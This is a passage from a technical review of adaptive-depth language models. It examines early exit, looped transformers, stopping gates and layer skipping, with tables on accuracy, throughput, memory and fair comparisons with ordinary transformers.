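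Results for one model don't carry over to a larger one either. English explanations needed a threshold of 0.89 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.99 in Qwen2.5-7B, where only 8.5% of tokens stopped early. Results also depend on the readout's training data. In the 24-layer model, a readout trained only on prose gave acceptable predictions for 66% of tokens in prose but 17% in code. A readout trained on prose, code and extraction together did nearly as well on each as one trained on that kind alone.

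Stopping depth may vary less across workloads in looped models. The continuous depth batching paper compares short instructions, chat requests and summaries of scientific papers, and finds only modest shifts in where Ouro's and Huginn's tokens stop at a given threshold. But those workloads don't isolate arithmetic or a second language, and the comparison doesn't hold each workload to the same standard of accuracy, the condition under which Kaplan's study finds its widest range. Even at a single threshold of 0.98, the share of tokens stopping early in Kaplan's study runs from 7.6% to 50.4%, so a tester can't assume that an average depth measured on one benchmark will hold on another.

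### Sixty problems with and without early exit

Arithmetic is the safest text for early exit when judged by acceptability. Kaplan checked this by counting correct answers. Three models each attempted 60 new word problems, first running in full and then with an exit halfway through their layers. The percentages are the share of tokens that stopped early.

| Model | Correct in full | Correct at threshold 0.7 | Correct at threshold 0.85 |
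|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 (55% early) | 11 (46% early) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 (69% early) | 34 (57% early) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 (78% early) | 40 (74% early) |

All three models solve every problem when they run in full, but at a threshold of 0.7 they lose between half and five-sixths of their correct answers. Raising the threshold to 0.85 helps the two larger models considerably but barely helps the smallest.

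The usual measure does not reveal this. Over all tokens in the arithmetic answers, the intermediate predictions were acceptable about 87% of the time in both Qwen models and 91% in Llama, and in each model this was the highest rate for any kind of text. The 90% requirement would have allowed thresholds between 0.30 and 0.39. The models failed even though the thresholds in the experiment were much stricter than the calibration required.

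One problem asks for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. The full model divided correctly and answered 15. With early exit, the model wrote a plausible introduction about dividing one quantity by another, but then gave the number of miles as 1000, which appears nowhere in the problem, and later began repeating itself.

### Why agreement with the full model misleads

Acceptability is a form of agreement with the full model, averaged over tokens, and most tokens in a worked solution are easy. Kaplan estimates that about five of the roughly 200 tokens in an answer determine the result. If the model got all five wrong and the other tokens right, agreement would fall by only 2.5 percentage points, while accuracy would fall to zero.

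Kaplan also suggests that the measure is too lenient at those tokens, because many digits can seem plausible just before a number. That may matter less here, because a model that solves every problem presumably gives most of its probability to the correct digit, which leaves little room for other digits in the acceptable set.

Errors also compound during generation. Agreement doesn't capture this because testers usually measure it on text written by the full model. If each token independently had a 1% chance of a damaging error, a 200-token answer would have no damaging errors only 13% of the time.

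In an extreme test of this, Kaplan made the 24-layer model take every token from its middle layer. The text stayed coherent for about eight tokens, and its perplexity under the full model was 178, compared with 1.70 for the full model's own text. Retraining the readout on the degraded text lowered perplexity to 16, but the text still stayed coherent for only about nine tokens. Using the full model for uncertain tokens keeps the text from drifting this far, but the results can be sensitive to the threshold. When Qwen2.5-7B extracted facts from passages, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.7 raised perplexity from 4.2 to 17.3.

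A looped model shows a milder form of the same gap between agreement and accuracy. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B and compared its predictions after two loops with those after the usual four. The two agreed on 95.4% of the tokens in the four-loop answers to GSM8K. But when the model generated its own answers, it solved 74.9% of the problems with two loops and 87.3% with four.

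Jin and colleagues' method reverses early exit by having new tokens skip the first loops and run only the last ones, with access to full-depth keys and values for earlier text. With two loops, this raised agreement to 98.4% and accuracy to 85.3%, so agreement ranked the two methods correctly. Predictions matched almost perfectly on the 68% of tokens where the full-depth model was at least 95% confident, but only 83% matched on the 6% of tokens where its confidence was below 50%. Average agreement therefore mostly reflects tokens that any reasonable method would get right.

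For six of its seven kinds of text, Kaplan's study does not show whether the answers stayed good. Early exit could introduce errors in prose, such as a wrong date or name, that would barely lower agreement and that no automatic check would catch. Kaplan recommends that every evaluation of early exit include at least one set of tasks with checkable answers and report those results separately.

The experiment shows that agreement can miss a collapse in accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens. The 60 problems come from ten templates. The three models have at most 8 billion parameters, and none was trained to make predictions halfway through. With so few problems, the difference between 10 and 11 correct answers is not meaningful. The scoring may also exaggerate the losses somewhat. A response counted as correct only if the right number was among its last three numbers,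 so a model that found the answer and then fell into repetition could have been marked wrong. Kaplan also did not separate the effect of wrong early tokens from that of approximate cache entries.

### Stopping token by token against a fixed depth

A stopping rule adds complexity, so it should beat running every token to the same depth when average computation is equal. For example, a model that averages three loops per token under the rule should score higher than the same model running three loops on every token.

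Some of Kaplan's results support using the model's confidence to decide when to stop. In the 24-layer model, running the full network on a regular schedule, regardless of confidence, gave a perplexity of 14.4 with half the full compute. Using confidence to choose which tokens went through the full network gave 3.2 with the same compute. But perplexity is one of the measures that did not reveal the arithmetic errors.

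Two papers test this on GSM8K with looped models and reach different conclusions. The continuous depth batching paper finds that deciding when to stop separately for each token gives higher accuracy than a fixed depth at every average depth, for both Ouro-1.4B and Huginn. Ouro performs well down to an average of about 2.5 loops out of four, and Huginn down to about eight out of 16. Jin and colleagues find a gain of less than 0.6 points, although they deliberately gave the stopping rule every advantage.

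| | Ouro-1.4B and Huginn | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | As released | Fine-tuned on instructions, then to answer after fewer loops |
| Stopping rule | Ouro's gate; for Huginn, change between loops | Ouro's gate |
| Tests | GSM8K | GSM8K and IFEval |
| Threshold | A range of values | Calibrated on the test questions |
| Skipped loops | Huginn: one slot for all loops | Computed anyway, to give later tokens a complete cache |
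| Gain over a fixed depth | Positive at every average depth, shown as curves | Less than 0.6 points |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The continuous depth batching paper shows the direction of the difference but gives no figure for its size, while Jin and colleagues put an upper limit on it. A gain of 0.6 points is about eight of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, and one curve could lie above another by that much at every point.

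If the gain on the released models is larger, several differences might explain it. Jin and colleagues trained their model to answer after one, two or three loops, which strengthens the fixed-depth baseline. This training also changed the vectors that the gate reads, which may have made the gate less accurate. Their version of Ouro also predicts from a mixture of all the loops a token has run, weighted by the gate, so the gate influences the answer even when the depth is fixed.

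How the prompt is processed could also matter. The continuous depth batching software always processes prompts at full depth and stops early only while generating. If the fixed-depth runs used fewer loops on the prompt too, they had a weaker representation of the question and the worked examples. Part of the advantage would then come from processing the prompt at full depth, not from choosing a depth for each token. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

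A larger gain was possible. Jin and colleagues' early-exit model solved 67% of GSM8K with two loops for every token, 79% with three and 82% with four. A rule that could identify the tokens that needed a third loop might have gained several points at an average of 2.5 loops. The gate gained little even with thresholds fitted to the test and a complete cache, which is fairly strong evidence that a well-chosen fixed depth does nearly as well as the gate for this model.

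### Where learned gates fall short

A stopping rule can perform poorly because it picks the wrong depth, or because the model's predictions at intermediate depths are poor and leave the rule no good options. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated these two causes on a synthetic task called MANO. The model evaluates an expression with up to ten arithmetic operations, all modulo 23, and can use up to six loops.

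Some models had a gate whose probabilities weighted the training loss at each loop, much as in Ouro's pretraining. Others had no gate and used weights fixed in advance, with more weight on earlier loops. The table shows the average number of loops needed to reach a given accuracy, over three training runs.

| Trained with | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% accuracy | Loops for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
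| Fixed weights | Same depth for every problem | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights | Gap between the two highest scores | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Simple gate | The gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Larger gate | The gate | 3.58 | Not reached |

Adaptive stopping here cuts the loops needed for 99% accuracy by more than half, using a simple confidence check on a model trained without a gate. But the models with learned gates needed more loops to reach 95% accuracy than the gateless model did at a fixed depth.

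Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. A new gate worked well on the model trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the original gate on the model that had trained together with one. They concluded that the main problem was the model's intermediate predictions, which joint training had made worse, rather than the gate's ability to choose between them.

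The difference nearly disappears on the released Ouro models. Popescu and colleagues compared the built-in gate with the best simple rule on six multiple-choice tests for each of two model sizes. The simple rule had higher accuracy in five of the 12 cases and used fewer loops in seven, but it did both in only three. Most accuracy differences were under one point and came from single runs. These tests also avoid the main danger in Kaplan's experiment, because the model doesn't have to continue a long text from its own early tokens.

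Generating calls to external software is a harder test, because an invalid function name or argument spoils the result. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) ran fine-tuned Ouro models at fixed depths from one to four loops and with the gate at five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8. On BFCL, which tests single calls and sets of independent calls, models using the gate scored the same as or slightly better than at the best fixed depth, with fewer loops on average. On NESTful, where later calls use the results of earlier ones, Ouro-2.6B succeeded as often with the gate as with four loops, again with fewer loops.

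This supports adaptive stopping in free generation, but matching the accuracy of four loops with a lower average is easy if the last loop adds little. On BFCL, Ouro-2.6B's accuracy had almost levelled off after three loops, so an operator could save much of the same computation by setting the model to three loops for every token. The gate's choices help only to the extent that they give higher accuracy than this fixed setting when the gate also averages three loops.

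### Choosing the threshold on separate data

Each threshold produces a different score, so a tester who tries several and reports the best one is also selecting for luck. Suppose five thresholds are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on a test of 500 questions. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the five runs were independent, the highest score would overstate the true accuracy by about 2.6 points on average. The runs share the same questions, which makes the bias smaller, but it can still matter because the advantages in dispute are often less than a point.

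The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and report the score on another. In the study of learned gates, Popescu and colleagues generated three separate sets of 50,000 MANO problems, for training, for choosing thresholds and for the final test. For Ouro, they chose the threshold on each benchmark's validation questions. HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA have no public answers for their test questions, so the researchers chose the threshold on 20% of the validation questions and tested on the other 80%.

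Calibrating the stopping threshold on the test questions always favours the adaptive method, because a fixed depth offers only a few settings. This bias would undermine a claim that adaptive stopping outperforms a fixed depth. Jin and colleagues calibrated this way but argued that the gain is small. The bias makes their conclusion safer, since the gain would probably have been even smaller with a threshold chosen on other data.

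The separate data used to choose a threshold also has to resemble the text on which the threshold will be used. A threshold from a benchmark's validation set suits that benchmark, but Kaplan's thresholds show how poorly it could work on another kind of text. The criterion for choosing the threshold matters as much as the data. Calibrating on arithmetic prompts would not have helped the models in Kaplan's experiment, because their thresholds were calibrated for acceptable tokens. Choosing a threshold by the number of correct answers would have revealed the problem immediately.

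A table of results may not show how the stopping threshold was chosen. In Popescu and colleagues' comparison, Ouro-2.6B's gate averages 2.5 loops on CommonsenseQA and 3.8 on OpenBookQA, with a threshold chosen separately for each benchmark. Someone who uses one threshold for both benchmarks may not be able to reproduce both results. Developers who report such scores should therefore say whether they used one threshold throughout and, if they didn't, also give the scores for a single common threshold.

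## How should the computation actually used be measured?

Most of the results so far count loops or layers per token. That measures depth, but it doesn't show how much time, memory or money a model needs. Testers have at least eight measures to choose from, and each one favours certain designs:

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out | Adaptive design it flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Size of the stored weights | How often the model uses each weight | Looped models |
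| Active parameters | Weights that process one token | Weights that other tokens in the batch need | Mixture-of-experts models |
| FLOPs | Amount of arithmetic | Memory traffic, waiting and software overhead | Layer skipping and early exit |
| Layers executed | Depth per token | Routers and confidence checks | Early exit with expensive checks |
| Latency | How long one user waits | How many users a server can handle | Early exit tested on one request at a time |
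| Throughput | Tokens a server produces per second | How long each user waits | Methods that hold tokens back to fill a batch |
| Memory | Space for weights and key-value cache | Time | Looped models that serve few requests |
| Price | What a customer pays | The provider's costs and margin | Any model that its provider sells cheaply |

The same change can improve throughput and worsen latency. In *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025) timed Llama-2-70B on an NVIDIA GB200 processor. Producing one token for each of 16 requests took 25.4 milliseconds, and producing one for each of 47 requests took 28.1 milliseconds. With the larger batch, each user waited 11% longer per token, but the server produced 2.7 times as many tokens per second.

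Price per token doesn't account for the length of the answer. Koi-4B's answers are about a third shorter at four loops than at one, so a provider could charge up to 48% more per output token without raising the average price of an answer.

### Rankings that reverse

In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argued that no single measure of efficiency is enough. Such measures mostly rise and fall together within one family of models, but they can diverge between designs, even though researchers often assume that they move together.

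"The Efficiency Misnomer" uses as its central example a comparison of the standard transformer with the Universal Transformer, which repeats one layer, and the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. The Universal Transformer did well for its number of parameters and the Switch Transformer did badly, but the ranking reversed relative to FLOPs or throughput. This is because the Universal Transformer uses each of its few parameters several times, while the Switch Transformer uses only some of its many parameters for each token. A researcher deciding which design to scale up could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same experiments, depending on the measure.

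*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence for looped models. The researchers trained a looped model and two ordinary ones on the same data and timed them on an NVIDIA H100. Memory use is given in GiB (roughly gigabytes) for texts of 4,096 tokens.

| | Ordinary, 1.4 billion parameters | Looped, 1.4 billion, 3 loops | Ordinary, 3.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
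| FLOPs per token | 2.67 billion | 7.60 billion | 7.60 billion |
| Tokens per second, one request | 499 | 173 | 174 |
| Memory, one request | 3.42 | 4.92 | 9.52 |
| Memory, 32 requests | 26.67 | 74.67 | 79.27 |
| GSM8K | 69.1% | 81.6% | 82.8% |

The looped model looks much better than the ordinary model with the same number of parameters, but its speed is close to that of the model with nearly three times as many. It uses 48% less memory than that larger model when serving one request, but only 6% less when serving 32 at once, because it stores separate keys and values for every loop and the cache soon takes up more memory than the weights.

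For mixture-of-experts models, the speed advantage depends on the batch. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, explain that the time a layer takes depends mainly on how many different experts the processor has to load from memory. If each token uses k of N experts, chosen evenly, a batch of B tokens needs on average

N · (1 − (1 − k/N)ᴮ)

experts. With 8 of 128 experts per token, one token needs 8 experts but a batch of 16 needs about 82. Halving the number of experts per token halves the expert FLOPs at any batch size, but by this formula it reduces the number of experts loaded by only 38% in a batch of 16 and 12% in a batch of 64. The saving in active parameters therefore overstates the saving in time.

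*The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026) estimates that an ordinary model as good as DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, would have 4.5 times the throughput on texts of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3's experts take up memory that the server could otherwise use for the caches of more requests. The estimate comes from a cost model, not from timings, and it depends on how large an ordinary model would have to be to match DeepSeek-V3.

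### Why skipped layers may save little time

To generate a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory. In small and medium batches, reading them often takes longer than the arithmetic, which is why Llama-2-70B handled 47 requests almost as quickly as 16. Skipping a layer for one token saves little time if another token in the batch still needs that layer's weights.

*vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) tested the released FlexiDepth model, which skips an average of 8 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. In a standard generation program, FlexiDepth produced 21.0% fewer tokens per second than the original model with one request at a time, and 14.6% fewer with eight. With one request, the routing took more time than the skipping saved. With eight, a layer had to run whenever any of the tokens needed it. Each token skips about half of the last 16 layers, the only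 ones FlexiDepth can skip, so if the tokens' routes were independent, all eight would skip a given layer only 0.4% of the time.

Early exit has the same problem. If 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers, a request running alone finishes about 3.1 times as fast. But all the tokens in a batch of 16 exit at that point only 19% of the time, and in a batch of 64 only 0.1% of the time.

A server can make the whole batch exit or continue together, but this can change the answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama-2-13B trained for early exit, in batches of 64. When each request ran alone, about half the tokens exited early and the model solved 21.6% of GSM8K problems. When the batch exited only if every token met the exit condition, 0.5% of tokens exited early. When it exited if a majority met the condition, 83.5% did, but accuracy fell to 3.2%. A speed measured under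 one batching rule therefore can't be paired with an accuracy measured under another.

Liu and colleagues' own system, DREX, lets tokens exit early when the model predicts them with confidence, and holds the others until it can process many of them in one pass through the deeper layers. This raises throughput, but some requests have to pause. Accuracy on GSM8K was 20.8%, close to the accuracy when requests ran alone. On news summarisation, models trained for early exit ran 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast with DREX as they did without early exit.

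Confidence checks also take time. In Kaplan's 1.5-billion-parameter model, one check uses as much computation as five layers. Even a high exit rate may save few layers. Jaber and Jaber (2026) report in *TIDE* that every prompt token exited early in a 32-layer model, but 95% of them exited at layer 31. This saves at most about 6% of the layer applications, and prompt processing took 7.2% less time. During generation, 98 to 99% of tokens exited early, but throughput rose by only 6.6%.

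Padding wastes part of the saving in other designs. Suppose an expert has a capacity of 24 tokens and receives 16. Software with fixed array sizes fills the eight empty places with zeros and processes them anyway. Even without a fixed capacity, processors handle tokens in blocks called tiles. *MoEMB* (2026) points out that skipping tokens saves no time until it empties a whole tile. With tiles of 64 tokens, for example, reducing an expert's load from 100 tokens to 70 saves no time, because both loads need two tiles.

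At small batch sizes, the time taken to launch each operation can affect latency more than the arithmetic does. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) found in *The Framework Tax* that widening a model's layers added FLOPs but no latency at small batch sizes, while adding layers increased latency. Recording all the operations once and replaying them as a unit removes much of the launch overhead, but this requires array sizes and the order of operations to stay fixed, and layer skipping tends to change them.

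### The effect of better software

Layer skipping need not cause these losses. Da and colleagues rebuilt a serving program so that it groups the tokens that need a layer and still records keys and values for those that skip it. They compared FlexiDepth in this program with the standard program, using the same prompts and answer lengths. At the highest load, FlexiDepth completed 11.3% more GSM8K requests per second. The average request took 36.8% less time at a load just below the standard program's limit, but only 6.6% less at a lighter load.

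The rebuilt program skips layers only when it estimates that skipping will save time, so the share of layers that run depends on how busy the server is. A tester who measures the compute used on an idle server may get a different figure from an operator serving many users.

FLOPs can also overstate the time a model needs. *InfuseLoop* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) overlaps the loops for successive tokens, so the model reads its weights once for all the overlapping loops. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, eight loops took only 23.3% longer to generate text than a single pass, although they applied the layers eight times as often. Running the eight loops one after another took about 7.7 times as long as running them in parallel. The parallel version averaged 43.1% over seven tests, slightly below the sequential version's 43.7% but above the 41.1% of the model without loops.

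Marchenko and colleagues sped up a looped model by having it draft four tokens with one loop each and then check them together with all four loops. Its speed for a single request rose from 128 to 211 tokens per second, with almost the same accuracy. But by a rough count, the model used about 1.5 times as many FLOPs per token, because it computed the drafts and discarded some of them.

### A saving counted only in FLOPs

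*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (Lee, Biloki and colleagues, 2026) compared early exit in ordinary and looped models, with and without experts. A token exited when the entropy of its prediction fell below a threshold, and the researchers counted the layers it skipped as FLOPs saved. At a saving of 10%, the looped models had perplexities of 50.2 without experts and 51.0 with them, compared with 55.4 and 75.7 for the ordinary models. Lee and colleagues state that they did not measure throughput.

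The results are good evidence that looped models make better predictions at intermediate depths, but they don't show that any of the four models would run faster. Counting the compute used by the confidence checks might strengthen the case for looping, because a model with two loops has one possible exit before the end, while the ordinary 16-layer model has 15. But FlexiDepth skipped 25% of its layers and still ran more slowly in standard software, so a 10% saving in FLOPs could easily fail to produce a speedup too.

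### Varying coefficients without skipped layers

Some models seem adaptive but always run every layer. FeatureGate multiplies each layer's output by a coefficient g that a small controller network computes for every token:

x → x + g · f(x)

The average coefficient is about 0.6, which a reader could mistake for 60% of the computation. In *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, Li, Shang and Luo separate three properties that such a model may or may not have:

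- The coefficients vary between inputs or tokens.
- The trained model depends on each input and token getting its own coefficients.
- The model executes less for some inputs or tokens than for others.

A chart of the coefficients can establish only the first. To test the second, the researchers designed an audit that caches the coefficients and replays them:

1. Run the unmodified model on a text and store every coefficient.
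2. Switch off the controller, run the model again with the stored coefficients, and check that the output is identical.
3. Repeat the run with coefficients from another text, with coefficients shuffled among tokens, or with a fixed profile of averages from separate texts.
4. Compare the loss in each run with the original loss.

The coefficients need to be stored first because, if the controller stayed on, changing a coefficient in one layer would alter the token's vector and lead the controller to compute different coefficients for later layers. The result would mix the effect of the change with the controller's response to it.

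The researchers applied the audit to FeatureGate models with 76 million parameters and to MUDDPythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose coefficients control how each layer combines the outputs of earlier layers. The table shows how much the loss rose:

| Change | FeatureGate | MUDDPythia |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients from another text | 0.0010 | 1.91 |
| Coefficients shuffled among tokens | 0.0019 | 2.96 |
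| Fixed profile | 0.0013 | 1.98 |
| Differences between layers removed | 0.098 | 7.42 |

For FeatureGate, the fixed profile has one coefficient per layer, and the last row uses the same coefficient everywhere. The share of the effect that the fixed profile retains is

1 − 0.0013 / 0.098 ≈ 98.7%

In models with 504 million parameters, it retains 99.4%. FeatureGate's coefficients vary between tokens, but the model hardly needs that variation. MUDDPythia clearly does, because its fixed profile raises loss by 1.98, which makes perplexity about seven times as high. That profile still retains 73% by the same formula, so the percentage is informative only alongside the change in loss.

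Neither model skips any layers. FeatureGate runs all 24 and takes 25.31 milliseconds per batch, 30.8% longer than the 19.36 milliseconds for the same transformer without coefficients. A third model that always ran 15 of the 24 layers was less accurate, but its latency was 36.7% lower, nearly matching the 37.5% of layers it skipped. Skipping the same layers for every token requires no router, and the processor never reads the skipped layers' weights.

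To adapt the audit to models that do skip layers, a tester could record each token's route and replay it on other text. If the score barely changed, a fixed selection of layers would probably do as well and run faster.

### What a compute report should contain

A report of realised compute should describe the same run that produced the test score, and should include at least these items:

| Item | What to state |
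|---|---|
| Mean | Average computation per generated token and per answer |
| Spread | Variation across inputs, including the most expensive ones |
| Unit | What the count covers, including routers, confidence checks and filling gaps in the cache |
| Hardware and software | Processor, number format, serving program, batch size and server load |
| Prompt | Its length, the depth at which the model processes it, and whether the total includes it |

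The mean depth per token and the mean depth per answer can differ considerably. If one answer has 100 tokens at 10 layers each and another has 900 tokens at 30 layers each, averaging over tokens gives 28 layers, while averaging the two answers' depths gives 20. The spread also matters because the same mean can come from uniform computation or from a mixture of answers that use very little and answers that use a lot. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) suggests reporting the 99th percentile of delay, which only 1% of cases exceed.

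Evaluations should report measured computation rather than targets, and use only exits that the model could choose in use. Some studies assume an ideal rule that knows where each token can safely exit. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) recommends measuring throughput with a real confidence test instead, since the test takes time and makes mistakes. The baseline should also run on efficient software. *MoEMB* found that a simple program running experts one after another was 5.7 to 8 times slower than an optimised one, so a speed-up over the simple program may be no advantage in practice.

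Prompt processing and generation need separate figures because different hardware limits usually determine their speed. The model processes a prompt's tokens together, so arithmetic is usually the limit and skipping layers can save time directly. During generation, the limit is usually memory traffic. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) times the two phases separately, after warm-up runs on different text, so that neither loading the model nor reusing a stored cache distorts the result. A combined time would depend on the ratio of prompt length to answer length in the test, so it would not predict the time for a service with a different ratio.

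## What makes a comparison with an ordinary transformer fair?

A fair comparison matches the models on whichever resource is scarce for the person relying on the result. This choice can change which design looks better, because looped models usually beat ordinary transformers with the same number of stored parameters but usually lose to those that use the same amount of computation.

### What a tester can hold equal

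| Held equal | Question it answers | Who needs the answer | What remains unequal for a looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | Which design does more with weights of a given size? | The maker of a phone or another device short of memory | It uses more FLOPs per token |
| Training data | Which design learns more from the same text? | A developer short of good text | It usually costs more to train |
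| Training FLOPs | Which design gives the best model for a training budget? | A developer with a fixed training budget | It sees less text or stores fewer parameters |
| Inference FLOPs | Which design gives the best answers for a given amount of computation? | A service that pays for each token | It stores fewer parameters |
| Layers applied | What does it cost to repeat layers instead of adding new ones? | A researcher choosing between designs | It stores fewer parameters |

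A tester can match several of these at once, but rarely all of them. Running 24 layers three times takes about as many FLOPs as running 72 different layers of the same width, but needs only a third of the parameters. An ordinary 72-layer model therefore matches the looped model's computation but has extra parameters. Cutting it to 24 layers would match the parameters but leave the looped model with extra computation.

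Comparing models of equal size puts designs that skip layers at a disadvantage, because a mixture-of-depths model computes less than an ordinary transformer of the same size. In the 2024 comparison at equal training FLOPs, the best mixture-of-depths models had extra parameters, which used the compute saved by skipping layers.

### One looped model under each convention

The looped model of Marchenko and colleagues, introduced above, shows how the result changes. Its 24-layer block has 1.4 billion parameters and ran four times in training. One of the two ordinary models it is compared with has the same 24 layers without the loop. The other has 72 layers and 3.9 billion parameters, so it applies as many layers as the looped model does in three loops. All three trained on the same 310 billion tokens.

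| | Ordinary, 1.4 billion | Looped, 3 loops | Looped, 4 loops | Ordinary, 3.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers applied per token | 24 | 72 | 96 | 72 |
| Inference FLOPs per token | 2.7 billion | 7.6 billion | 10.1 billion | 7.6 billion |
| Training FLOPs per token | 8.0 billion | 32.0 billion | 32.0 billion | 22.8 billion |
| GSM8K | 69.1% | 81.6% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 38.6% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 58.6% |
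| MMLU | 46.5% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| HellaSwag | 57.3% | 58.9% | 59.3% | 67.9% |

The looped model, with either three or four loops, beats an ordinary model of equal size and training data on all 12 benchmarks in the study. But a larger ordinary model that uses the same inference FLOPs, which here also means applying the same number of layers, matches or beats the looped model on all 12. Its lead is about one point or less in mathematics and on DROP, but nine points on HellaSwag. Marchenko and colleagues suggest that the larger model's additional parameters may store more facts.

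With four loops, the looped model beats the larger one on GSM8K and DROP, but it then uses a third more inference compute, so the comparison is no longer at equal compute.

Marchenko and colleagues did not compare the models at equal training FLOPs. With the looped model's training compute, the smaller ordinary model could process about four times as much text, or 1.24 trillion tokens, and the larger one 1.4 times as much. The larger model would fairly clearly match or beat the three-loop model at equal training compute, since it already does so with 29% less.

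The smaller model's chances are harder to judge, but a second, longer experiment gives some indication. A looped model trained on 419 billion tokens beat an ordinary model of the same size trained on 839 billion on eight of 11 tests, scoring 33.8% against 25.4% on GSM8K. Despite the extra text, the ordinary model had used only half as much training compute. It was also tested halfway through a training stage, before its learning rate had finished falling, which probably lowered its scores.

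*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) makes the missing comparison, using models of about 113 million parameters. The table gives their training compute and their compute per generated token relative to the first model.

| Model | Training tokens | Training FLOPs | Inference FLOPs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.50 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.308 |
| Looped | 1.50 billion | 1.22 | 1.22 | 3.289 |
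| Ordinary with more layers | 1.50 billion | 1.22 | 1.22 | 3.268 |
| Ordinary with more text | 1.83 billion | 1.22 | 1.00 | 3.250 |

The looped model outperforms an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. But using the extra training compute to add new layers works better, and using it to train on more text works best and produces a model that needs less compute to run. At this scale, a developer with a fixed amount of training compute would have no reason to choose the loop.

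### The confound of equal loop counts

Comparing models at the same loop count does not equalize any of the quantities in the first table. The two small looped models that Viakhirev and colleagues compared on the circuit task, discussed earlier, illustrate the problem. The experiment also included an ordinary 24-layer transformer and a second task, following one pointer through a list. At their trained loop counts, both looped models apply 24 layers per token, the same as the ordinary transformer.

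| Model | Trained loop count | Circuit, 32 loops | Layers applied at 32 loops | Circuit, 8 times the trained loops | Pointer, 8 times the trained loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 4 | 90.7% | 192 | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| 12 layers | 2 | 83.8% | 384 | 91.8% | 73.3% |
| 24 layers | 1 | 49.0% | 768 | 82.8% | 73.7% |

At 32 loops, the ordinary stack's circuit score falls to the level of guessing. But the stack is then running at 32 times its trained loop count and applying four times as many layers as the first model, so the scores are weak evidence that training with more loops makes a model far more robust.

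Running each model at eight times its trained loop count removes both problems, because all three then apply 192 layers. No difference between them is detectable on the circuit task, but six training runs of each model are too few to rule one out. A difference would be detectable only if one model's runs beat the other's in about 86% of pairings, and the six-layer model's runs beat the ordinary stack's in about two-thirds.

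On the pointer task, the six-layer model still leads both others by 22 points. Only its lead over the ordinary stack is statistically significant (p = 0.026), and it would not remain so after correcting for the eight comparisons the researchers made. The models have just 19 to 76 million parameters. All three score at least 99.5% on both tasks at the loop counts used in training, and the differences appear only at higher counts.

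Matching the models by multiples of the trained loop count still leaves them different in size. The six-layer model has a quarter of the ordinary stack's parameters, so even if the two performed equally well, it would be the better choice on a device short of memory, at least for tasks like these that require no stored facts.

### What a repeated layer is worth

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured how much worse models perform when they repeat layers instead of adding new ones. They trained 116 models that all applied 20 layers per token. The first two and last two layers ran once. The middle 16 were either 16 different layers, eight layers run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. At a given width, these models use almost the same FLOPs per token in training and at inference, so the main difference is how many parameters they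 store.

They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. In this version, size means an effective number of parameters:

effective parameters = N_once + r^φ · N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the loop count. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra loops would add nothing. The best fit for φ was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

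Running a block four times is therefore worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 different blocks, but takes as much computation as running four. In the researchers' example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with 1 billion. It would therefore predict text better than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, but worse than one trained with the same amount of computation.

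The exponent depends on how the models are built and trained. To save compute, developers often calculate the training signal for only the last few loops. This lowered the loss, because the saved compute was used to train on more text, but it also reduced the exponent to 0.38. Passing information between loops along two parallel streams instead of one raised the exponent to 0.65, and the two-loop model then matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. The ordinary models did not get an equivalent improvement, so that comparison is less fair.

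The 116 training runs were small, but the gap did not shrink at about 20 times the compute of the largest. At that scale, a four-loop model's loss was 0.061 higher than an ordinary model's, within the earlier range of 0.05 to 0.08. On mathematical word problems, however, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The exponent therefore measures how well looped models predict text, but how it relates to reasoning is unresolved.

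### The case for two loops

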